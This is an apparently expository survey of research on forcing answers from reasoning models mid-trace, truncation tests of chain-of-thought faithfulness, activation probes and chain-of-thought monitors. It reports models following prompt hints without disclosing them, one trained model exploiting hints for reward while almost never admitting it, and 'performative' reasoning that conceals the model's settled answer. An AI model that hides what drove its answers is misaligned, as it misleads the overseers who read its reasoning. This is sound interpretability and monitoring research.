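# Do answers elicited in the middle of a model's reasoning show what it believes?

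## How an answer is drawn from unfinished reasoning, and what it could show

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The trace can run from a few lines to many thousands of words and often includes several possible answers along the way. Researchers who want to know when the model arrived at its answer cut the trace short, make the model answer immediately, and treat the result as what it believed at that moment. This assumes that the model already held a belief when it was interrupted. The interruption might instead have produced the answer, much as a person questioned by a pollster may offer an opinion on a law they had never heard of before.

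A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the numbers at every position. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. From the activations at the last token in the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process produces both the reasoning trace and the answer. They are separated by a special marker, the end-of-thinking token, which a reasoning model learns to write when its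 reasoning is done.

The model's weights are fixed after training, so its activations depend only on the text so far, apart from tiny numerical differences between runs. An experimenter who saves the text up to some point can therefore return the model to the same state as often as she likes and ask it a different question each time, which is impossible with a person.

### Cutting the trace

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which truncated models' reasoning to test its faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for current reasoning models. The model first writes its whole trace, which the researchers split into sentences R₁ to Rₙ. They then take the question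 and a prefix of the trace, which runs up to some sentence Rᵢ. After the prefix they insert the end-of-thinking token, although the model had not chosen to stop there, and the opening characters of an answer.

The opening depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions it is `{"answer": "`, so that the natural next token is a letter. For numerical problems it is the start of the box in which the prompt asks for the result, and where the model has to pick a software tool, it is the start of a command, up to the place where the tool's name belongs. Whatever the model writes next is the forced answer Aᵢ. Doing this after every sentence yields an answer trajectory,

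A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ,

in which A₀ is the answer with no reasoning at all. The settling point is the smallest i for which Aᵢ = Aᵢ₊₁ = … = Aₙ, in other words the earliest prefix after which the forced answer no longer changes. One can find it only in hindsight. A model that has given the same forced answer for thirty sentences may still switch at the thirty-first.

Researchers can also record how strongly the model favours each option. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) take the raw score z that the model assigns to each of the four letters as the next token, and convert the scores into probabilities with the usual formula:

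p(k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)].

The four numbers always add up to one, so a model that gave all four letters together a two percent chance, and continuing its reasoning the other 98 percent, could still come out as 90 percent in favour of B. Boppana and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing openings after which the model most often answered immediately with a letter, and by collecting a letter's score only when it was among the twenty most likely next tokens.

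Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, stop at every 512th token and open a separate branch, where they close the reasoning and ask for an answer of at most 48 tokens. The original trace continues unchanged. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes how this works. The program stores the computations already done for the trace in a cache, copies the cache, and adds the stop sentence only to the copy. Researchers can therefore force answers at any number of points in a trace without adding the requests to the trace itself.

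### Other readouts from the same prefix

A forced answer is one of several readouts that researchers take from a prefix. Another comes from an activation probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, that uses some of the model's activations to predict a chosen quantity. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim. A probe's output means different things depending on what researchers trained it to predict. Boppana and colleagues train theirs to predict the model's final answer, whereas Datta and colleagues' probe estimates whether the forced answer at a given step already matches the final one. Neither probe was trained on an independent record of what the model believed partway through its reasoning, because no such record exists.

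A reading model, which the papers call a "CoT monitor", is a second language model that is given the reasoning text but not the activations. Boppana and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instruct it to infer which option the other model is leaning toward, tell it not to solve the question on its own, and allow it to reply "N/A" if the text so far shows no leaning. Without the "N/A" reply, it would have to guess in those cases, and its guesses would partly reflect its own knowledge of the subject.

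Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares this stated confidence with forced answers and a probe. The percentage is text that the model writes on request, not one of the probabilities in the formula above, so every doubt about the forced answer also applies to it.

With fresh continuations, the experimenter returns to the prefix and has the model finish its reasoning several times, without asking it a question. Because a program picks each token partly at random, the runs can differ, and the share that ends in B estimates the chance that B is the eventual answer. The method takes a lot of compute, and its estimate at a single prefix is imprecise. Zhou and colleagues draw four continuations per point in their main experiment, so one run can move the estimate by 25 percentage points. The figures are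 therefore more informative when averaged over hundreds of points.

### What "belief" may mean

When a paper reports what a model believed after ten sentences of reasoning, "believed" may mean the answer the model would give if stopped there. A forced answer measures this almost by definition, at least for one stop signal and one answer opening. Belief in this sense is a real disposition that the model had before anyone asked, as sugar is soluble before it meets water. But it takes very little to have one, because a model is disposed to answer any question in some way. It has some disposition to complete the sentence "My favourite prime minister of Atlantis is", and nobody would conclude that it has views on the matter.

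Another meaning is the answer the model is heading for. Suppose a model has just started to multiply 17 by 24 and reliably gets such problems right. Nearly all fresh continuations will end at 408. The model may not represent 408 internally yet, because following the procedure can be enough to get it there. Zhou and colleagues define "commitment" as the chance that the answer the model would give now is correct, and "verdict" as the chance that the answer it would give later is correct.

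Papers that use probes often mean a third thing, information that a classifier can decode from the activations. But the model may not use that information. If the chemistry questions in a test usually had the answer C, a probe could do well by detecting the topic, which the activations surely encode, even if the topic played no part in the model's choice.

In the sense closest to ordinary speech, a belief is a state that guides behaviour. Someone who believes that the shop has closed does not walk there, but would if the belief changed. In a language model, such a state would have to affect both the reasoning and the answer that the model goes on to write. Decoding alone cannot show that a state has this effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pairs decoding with steering, in which researchers alter the model's activations and look for a change in its output.

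Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal concerns this last and most demanding sense. They look for beliefs inside the model partly because the standard way of eliciting beliefs from people does not work for language models. An experimenter can pay a person who announces a probability x for some claim 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. For someone whose degree of belief is p, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(p − x), so it is highest when they honestly report x = p. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it.

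They instead offer four criteria for calling an internal representation, together with the probe or other method that decodes it, belief-like. *Accuracy* requires the decoded values to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the truth, since ascribing beliefs is partly meant to explain why the model does so well. Accuracy isn't enough on its own, because tests need settled facts, and among settled facts "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online", so a probe could be following either of those. *Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent with one another, obey the rules of probability, and survive rewording. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value. The method must also extend to combinations, so that if it can decode two sentences, it can decode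 their conjunction. But a representation of what most Westerners believe would also pass the coherence test if those beliefs are tolerably coherent, which they may be.

*Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way instead, but then researchers could not read its beliefs on the interesting questions, where they do not know the answer themselves. *Use* requires that the model draw on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it settles what to write. Researchers can test for this by altering the relevant activations and checking whether performance gets worse. But nobody has a full account of what a model does with its beliefs. A truthful model and a deceitful one would both work better with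 true beliefs than with false ones, yet they would write quite different things. All four criteria come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model satisfies them.

Applying the criteria to unfinished reasoning takes some care, because Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about belief at a single time and offer only remarks on how it changes. The textbook rule is that someone who learns E should move from the probabilities P₀ to P₀ conditional on E. In the middle of a trace it is hard to say what E would be, because the model has usually received nothing new since the question and has only worked some things out. People also change their minds by calculating, so a switch from one forced answer to another is not evidence against belief. A wrong answer halfway through isn't either, because it could accurately report a false belief. Scoring forced answers for correctness therefore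 does not show whether they report a belief.

### How the asking can produce the answer

An elicitation artefact is a feature of an elicited answer that comes from the way it was asked for. Forced answering can produce at least three kinds. One is the constructed answer, which the model forms in response to the question without having held an earlier opinion. The format almost guarantees that the model will give some letter, whether or not its reasoning had made any progress. Boppana and colleagues point out that the model also runs a few further rounds of computation over the inserted text before it answers, with access to the activations of the whole prefix, so it can combine information that it had not yet put together. Getting the same answer repeatedly is not evidence of an earlier opinion, as it would be with a person, because a model that starts from the same text in the same state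 will construct the same answer each time, apart from the element of chance in picking tokens.

Another kind of answer follows a cue in the prompt. Stop signals differ a good deal. Lanham and colleagues add a question that asks for the "single, most likely answer". The stop prompt in *REChart* (2026), a paper on models that edit charts, begins with "Time is up." Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the openly available Qwen3 models, supplies a stop phrase that mentions limited time. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) uses that phrase but also tests the end-of-thinking token alone, so that an effect of haste would show up as a difference between the two conditions.

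Researchers can also plant a cue. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes appending a sentence to the prefix before forcing a choice. In one condition the sentence asserts that the model's second-ranked action is correct, and in another a neutral sentence of similar form names no action. If the choice follows the assertion but is unaffected by the neutral sentence, the assertion's content made the difference. Such a switch doesn't clearly count against belief, because a person who held a view loosely would also give it up on being told it was wrong, and the planted sentence reads like one of the model's own conclusions.

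Asking for an answer can also change the reasoning that follows, an effect survey researchers call reactivity. If the request and the reply stay in the trace, everything the model writes afterward builds on them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses this dependence by inserting text at the start of a trace, which the model then continues as though it had written the text itself. A well-run experiment avoids reactivity by asking in a separate branch, which leaves the original trace unchanged. Survey researchers can't do the same with a human respondent. Reactivity also returns when a working system has to state its current answer as it reasons.

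### An invented case

Take a made-up question. A coat costs 150 euros; the shop raises the price by 20 percent and a month later cuts the new price by 20 percent. What does the coat cost now? The options are (A) 150, (B) 144, (C) 156 and (D) 120. The model writes that the price goes up by a fifth and then down by a fifth. It goes on: a fifth of 150 is 30, so after the rise the coat costs 180. Here the researchers cut. Left alone, the trace would take 36 from 180 and arrive at 144, option B. Suppose the readouts at the cut are these:

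| Readout | Result at the cut (invented) |
|---|---|
| Forced answer | A 60%, B 30%, C 6%, D 4% |
| Stated confidence | "80 percent sure" of A |
| Activation probe, trained on final answers | B 70% |
| Reading model | N/A |
| Twenty fresh continuations | 19 end in B, one in A |

The model may well be disposed to answer A now and still be heading for B, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove anyone wrong. The probe agrees with the continuations because researchers trained it on final answers. The dispute is over whether the model took the price to be 150 before anyone interrupted it.

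On the belief reading, the model believed the forced answer when it gave it. The two changes of a fifth seem to cancel, and the model thought they did until the next line of arithmetic corrected it. The forced answer should then follow the content, so if "150" is moved to option C, the model should answer C. Forcing the answer with a bare end-of-thinking token or with a phrase about limited time should give much the same result. The model should also say no if it is asked on another branch whether the coat is now cheaper than at the start.

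If the answer is an artefact of how it was elicited, it should fail at least one of these tests. A model that favours the first letter when it has no better basis for answering will still answer A after the options are swapped. If the hint of haste prompts a quick guess, using the bare token should shift the answer towards B. And if the model makes up a new answer to each question, it may give 150 as the price and then agree that the coat has become cheaper.

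Even if the answer passes all these tests, the model may have constructed it on demand. It could build each reply from the same stock association, that a rise and an equal cut cancel out, and the replies would then agree even though none of them existed beforehand. To investigate further, researchers would have to look at the activations before the stop signal and try to change them. Suppose they find a pattern there from which they can decode "150", and weaken it. If the model already believed the answer was 150, this should affect the uninterrupted trace as well as the forced answer. For example, some continuations from the original prefix might remark, on reaching 144, that the price has not come back to 150 after all, and weakening the pattern should make such remarks rarer. If the model constructs the answer on demand, either the pattern should appear only after the answer opening, or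 weakening it should change the forced answer but not the continuations.

Another possibility, suggested by the probe's 70 percent for B, is that the model has already worked out 144 internally and the forced answer reports it poorly. If so, weakening whatever pattern the probe relies on should make the continuations go wrong more often than one time in twenty. If they still reach 144 at the same rate, the probe had found information about where the trace would end that the model was not using to get there.

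## Truncation and hint experiments on the faithfulness of reasoning, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short to test its faithfulness, meaning whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, not to find out what a model believed halfway through. A model might settle on an answer from the question alone and then write plausible sentences that have no influence on it. In that case, removing those sentences should not change the answer.

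### The truncation test of 2023

The main model had 175 billion parameters, and the AI company Anthropic had trained it as a helpful assistant. Unlike today's reasoning models, it reasoned because the prompt began its reply with "Let's think step by step", and its reasoning averaged four sentences. For each question, the researchers collected 100 reasoning traces. They cut each one off after its first sentence, its second, and so on, and also removed it entirely. They then counted how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full trace.

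To get one number per task, they plotted the percentage of matches against the share of the trace that they had kept, and measured the area between this curve and the line at 100 percent. Suppose the answers match in 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 percent of cases after none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the trace. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.35. An area of zero would mean that the cuts never changed the answer. The eight tasks, all multiple-choice, differed widely:

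| Task | Kind of question | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
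| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | School science, harder | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | School science, easier | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time in the bottom three tasks and more than 60 percent of the time in AQuA. LogiQA has the second-largest area even though reasoning barely improved accuracy on it, so the reasoning text can determine an answer without making it more likely to be correct.

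Lanham and colleagues also had a language model write a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, then let the original model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as before. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over answering directly, which is evidence against the idea that the model only needed the extra computation. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit of reasoning probably didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing either.

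The result that drew most attention came from a series of Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues compared only the answers each model gave with no reasoning and with full reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed their answers less often, and every model changed them less often on easier sums. The researchers suggested that a more capable model can often answer without its reasoning and so relies on it less. They advised choosing a less capable model where faithful explanations matter.

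These findings are about one company's assistants, before models were trained to write traces of thousands of words. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size experiment on three openly available model families. In the Llama 2 models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models again changed their answers less. But the turning point, which was at 13 billion parameters in the original experiment, came at about one billion in the Pythia family.

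### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if further sentences no longer change the answer, the model probably wrote them after the conclusion "was already inevitable". They called such reasoning post-hoc, but warned against equating post-hoc with unfaithful. Reasoning that isn't post-hoc isn't necessarily faithful, "nor does being post-hoc exclude faithfulness". A mathematician who writes down a proof she found yesterday is reasoning post-hoc, but the proof may still accurately describe how she found it.

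An unchanged answer does not show that the model believed it all along, and the table shows one reason why. On ARC (Easy), the model was right 96 percent of the time both with and without reasoning. The two answers must therefore agree on at least 92 percent of the questions, because at most 8 percent were answered wrongly in either condition. This is true whether the model held the answer from the start, derived it from the written steps, or constructed it when asked. On AQuA, the answers could differ on far more of the questions.

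A weak model's answers with and without reasoning can also agree because it nearly always picks the same letter. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the rate of agreement, U, by N, the rate at which the model keeps the same letter when it answers without reasoning and the experimenter shuffles the options. A model that picks A 90 percent of the time regardless of content might have U = 0.9 and N = 0.9, for a ratio of 1. A model that picks the correct option wherever it appears might also have U = 0.9. With four options, shuffling leaves the correct option at its old letter about one time in four, so N is about 0.25 and the ratio is 3.6.

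After this correction, the small Pythia models no longer looked especially unfaithful. But differences in accuracy now accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the measure (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5 percent before the correction. Part of this is built into the ratio, since knowing the answers raises U and lowers N. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure may reveal little about faithfulness beyond how accurate the model is. These results don't show that the model lacked an early belief. A model that gets 96 percent of school science questions right without reasoning presumably already has the relevant knowledge. But agreement between the two answers can't establish that the model already had that particular answer.

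Even if the answer given after two of four sentences matches the final answer, this may only mean that the second sentence supplied what the model needed. A changed answer is ambiguous too. A trace may present the case for a wrong option before rejecting it, and cutting the trace just before the rejection leaves text that favours that option. The traces also nearly always stated the answer towards the end, so some late changes may come from the model copying it.

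Different tests of faithfulness can also give different results. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning with a format in which the model poses and answers subquestions. The truncation score, an area like the one above on a scale of 0 to 100, was nearly the same for both, at 10.8 for ordinary reasoning and 11.7 for subquestions. Inserted mistakes, however, changed 9.6 percent of the answers with ordinary reasoning and 28.7 percent with subquestions. A model can evidently need little of its reasoning to reach an answer and still follow mistakes inserted into that reasoning.

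### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Truncation gives researchers no record of what caused the answer. In hint experiments, they add a possible cause themselves. They ask a question with and without a cue that favours some option, often a wrong one. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. They never interrupt the model, so no stop signal can distort the result.

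Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated both with different questions and a later model. With chain-of-thought reasoning, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by 21.3 percentage points, and they never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning. The pattern of A's lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 in the original experiment. The models acknowledged that pattern in essentially none of the traces that either team inspected.

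The best-known figures for reasoning models come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which Young (2026) summarises and extends in *Lie to Me*. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. A model that had learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning disclosed them less than 2 percent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space probably doesn't fully explain the omissions.

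Young used the same six categories on twelve open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that option. One of the six only moved the target to position A and rarely had an effect. The other five, which were written into the prompt, changed 10,276 answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A second procedure first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unmatched traces to a panel of three models:

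| Hint in the prompt | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

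The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the two methods define disclosure differently. The phrase search accepted any matching mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace can include the professor's view and a supposedly independent check of it even when the hint determined the answer. Disclosure rates also depend heavily on the set-up. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues had found 39 percent. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and broader criteria explain the difference. Some changes of answer may not have been caused by the hint, because any change to the prompt can alter a model's answer to a hard question. In those cases, the model would have nothing to disclose.

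In a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final replies did. Young takes this as evidence that models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their replies on purpose. That seems too strong, since the prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them.

Hint experiments show that something outside the stated reasoning can change an answer, but not when the change happens. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model can draw on it at every token. The model might adopt the suggested option at once and then argue for it, which later papers would count as performative reasoning. Or it might favour its own answer until the last line and switch only as it writes the answer letter. Both traces would count as undisclosed influence, though the model's intermediate beliefs would be quite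 different.

### Can reasoning carry a hint without naming it?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every omission unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, they argue, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. They tested this by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the trace written for x, cₕ the trace written for xₕ, and p the probability of the hinted option. Then

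direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

They measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the question but keeping the trace written without it, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the trace written with the hint present. Suppose the hinted option starts at 10 percent, rises to 25 percent when only the hint is added, and rises to 60 percent when only the trace is replaced. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 50.

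In three small models, with the hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning passed some of the hint's influence on to the answer even though the traces never acknowledged the hint. In Alibaba's larger Qwen3-32B, however, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted option less likely. These results are evidence that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't disclose the hint, but they are weaker evidence that it faithfully explains the answer. A trace that argues for option C because a professor recommended it, but presents the argument as independent, can determine the answer and still mislead the reader about why the model chose C.

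Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question and measured the chance that at least one of k traces discloses the hint. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90 percent at k = 16. But if each trace has only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent, while 87 percent of the traces still omit it. They reply that the curves stayed almost flat for other hints in the small models, which they take to mean that the kind of hint determines whether a model can disclose it at all. However, a curve also stays flat if the chance per trace is close to zero, so the flat curves don't show that the models can't disclose those hints. Only 36 percent of the disclosures their automatic judge reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. The comparisons with other faithfulness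 tests gave the same results when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

Zaman and Srivastava also examined the model's state during reasoning more directly, using the logit lens, which translates activations in intermediate layers into the words they most support. In traces that never mentioned the hint, words such as "professor" appeared in the activations near the word "answer", at transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that information about the hint was active while the model reasoned, but it doesn't show that the model had already accepted the hinted option. Because the researchers picked out the places where such words appeared, the patterns also don't show how much the words mattered.

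### From changed answers to changed probabilities

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. If a model gives an option 55 percent at the cut and 96 percent at the end, the answer is the same both times although the remaining reasoning made it much more secure. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a version of the truncation test that registers this. For a question q, a trace with steps r₁ to rₙ and the model's answer a, the truncation faithfulness of step i is

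sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

The second term is the log-probability of the same answer after removing step i and everything that follows it. With natural logarithms, a score of s means that the full trace makes the answer eˢ times as likely as the shortened one. Take the question about the 150-euro coat again, and suppose the model finally answers 144 with a probability of 96 percent:

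| Step | Probability of "144" if the trace stops before this step (invented) | Truncation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The price rises by a fifth, then falls by a fifth. | 12% | ln(0.96/0.12) = 2.08 |
| 2. A fifth of 150 is 30, so it rises to 180. | 15% | ln(0.96/0.15) = 1.86 |
| 3. A fifth of 180 is 36, which leaves 144. | 30% | ln(0.96/0.30) = 1.16 |
| 4. So the answer is 144. | 95% | ln(0.96/0.95) = 0.01 |

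The average score is 1.28. Each score covers a step and all later steps, so a single step's contribution is its score minus the next step's score. Step 3 contributes 1.15, more than the other steps combined. Step 4's low score means that the first three steps had already determined the answer, but it is not good evidence that the model believed the answer was 144 before it started.

In the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had an average truncation score of 3.47 on school mathematics problems but only 0.15 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. These scores correspond to typical factors of about 32 and 1.2. They then trained the model to depend more on its reasoning by replacing individual steps with irrelevant facts, letting the model continue, and training it on continuations where the change had made the original answer less likely. The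 truncation scores rose to 4.66 and 0.35 with no significant change in accuracy. Without the part of the training that rewarded correct answers, the model became even more sensitive to altered steps, but its accuracy in mathematics fell to 39 percent. Strong dependence on the text therefore doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and Swaroop and colleagues describe their scores as proxies for faithfulness.

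Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, explain why one such score can't be enough. They picture information flowing from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, with a possible shortcut straight from P to A. Faithful reasoning must meet three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning largely determines the answer. In symbols, H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known, is low.
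- *Completeness*: the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. An undisclosed hint that acts directly on the answer violates this.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Removing the reasoning tests only whether it is necessary for the answer. Jia and colleagues checked such a test by comparing two models on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. But blocking access to the reasoning shifted the distribution over answers less in Qwen3-8B, so the test ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning ranked them correctly. However, this is only one pair of models, and the researchers again judged faithfulness by whether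 the reasoning mentions the hint, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

A training experiment in the same paper shows that the training method can change how often a model discloses the hints it follows without much changing how often it follows them. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model became less likely to disclose the hints it followed as training progressed. In a modified version of the training, only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the changes in the model's weights. The model trained this way followed wrong hints about as often, but continued to disclose them in its reasoning.

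All three conditions concern the prompt, the text and the answer, not what the model believes along the way, so reasoning can meet them even if the model reached its conclusion before it started writing. Suppose a model works out 144 internally as soon as it reads the question about the coat, writes out the calculation anyway, and then copies the result from its own last line. The text determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing the last line changes what the model copies.

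## Probes, forced answers and a reading model compared on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

A model that has its answer from the start can write the same trace as one that needs the calculation. To tell such cases apart, Boppana and colleagues (ICML 2026) took three readouts from the same unfinished traces: an activation probe, a forced answer and the judgement of a reading model. On easy questions, the probe and the forced answer predicted the model's final answer long before the reading model could infer it from the text.

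Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in between performative, because the model keeps writing as if the question were open when it is already confident of its answer. They do not mean that the model deceives anyone. Training rewards a correct final answer, and a trace can help the model reach one without showing a reader how confident the model already is.

### Three readouts from the same traces

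Most of the experiments use DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders can record their activations. The questions come from two multiple-choice tests with four options each. MMLU-Redux is a checked version of the MMLU exam questions, and the researchers used the 5,280 that remained after they dropped items its annotators had marked as faulty. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 harder questions from GPQA. MMLU mainly requires recalling facts, whereas GPQA usually requires several steps of inference. The models reasoned normally, and the researchers counted each paragraph of a trace as one step.

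The simplest kind of probe takes the activations at a single token and scores each option by a weighted sum of those numbers. For R1 on MMLU, such a linear probe matched the final answer only 31.85 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe, which combines all the tokens up to the cut. If hₜ stands for the activations at token t in some layer, the probe gives option k the score

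zₖ = a₁(vₖ · h₁) + a₂(vₖ · h₂) + … + a_T(vₖ · h_T).

The weights aₜ are positive and add up to one. They depend on a learned list of numbers q, with aₜ proportional to exp(q · hₜ), so the probe can learn to give most tokens almost no weight. It uses four more lists, v_A to v_D, to measure how strongly the activations at a token support each option. If three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their support for option B is 4, 1 and 0, then z_B = 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.0. The probe turns the four scores into probabilities with the same formula the researchers use for forced answers.

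Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict the letter that the model gave at the end of its trace, whether or not that letter was correct. They trained the probes on prefixes of random length so that they could predict the answer from any point in the trace. The best probe for R1 predicted its final answer 87.98 percent of the time on 528 new MMLU questions, averaged over all positions in a trace and then over questions. Picking the best layer by its test score inflates this figure a little, but not enough to explain the gap between it and 31.85 percent. They then applied the probes to GPQA without further training, where accuracy averaged 67.77 percent for R1 and 50.74 percent for GPT-OSS.

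To force an answer from R1, they insert the end-of-thinking token followed by `{ "answer": "`, much the same text that Datta and colleagues use. The model then writes the single most probable next token. The original question had asked for the answer in the same format, so only the timing of the request is unusual.

The reading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is instructed to be cautious, treating a passage as neutral if it only goes through the options and looking for phrases such as "so this seems correct" or "we can rule this out".

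### A difference of slopes

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, while the reading model reached similar accuracy only later. Some of R1's probes did better than chance before the model had finished processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three readouts started much lower and improved gradually. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar improvement for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. However, it measures whether the answer from the truncated trace is correct, rather than whether it matches the final answer.

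To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided the traces into twentieths, plotted each readout's accuracy against position, and smoothed the curves. They then averaged the difference between the slopes:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reading model's accuracy|.

They calculated the same quantity with the forced answer in place of the probe.

| Model and test | Probe against reading model | Forced answer against reading model |
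|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80 to 96 percent over a whole trace and the reading model's rises from 10 to 90 percent. The slopes are 0.16 and 0.80, so the measure is 0.64. Here the probe could often decode the answer before the text revealed it. Now suppose the probe rises from 30 to 70 percent and the reading model from 10 to 50. The slopes are equal and the measure is zero, although the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. A value near zero therefore means that the two readouts improve at the same pace, and the text may still never reveal everything. Boppana and colleagues informally define performativity as the gap in accuracy itself, which is closer to the idea of an undisclosed answer than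 the slopes in their table are.

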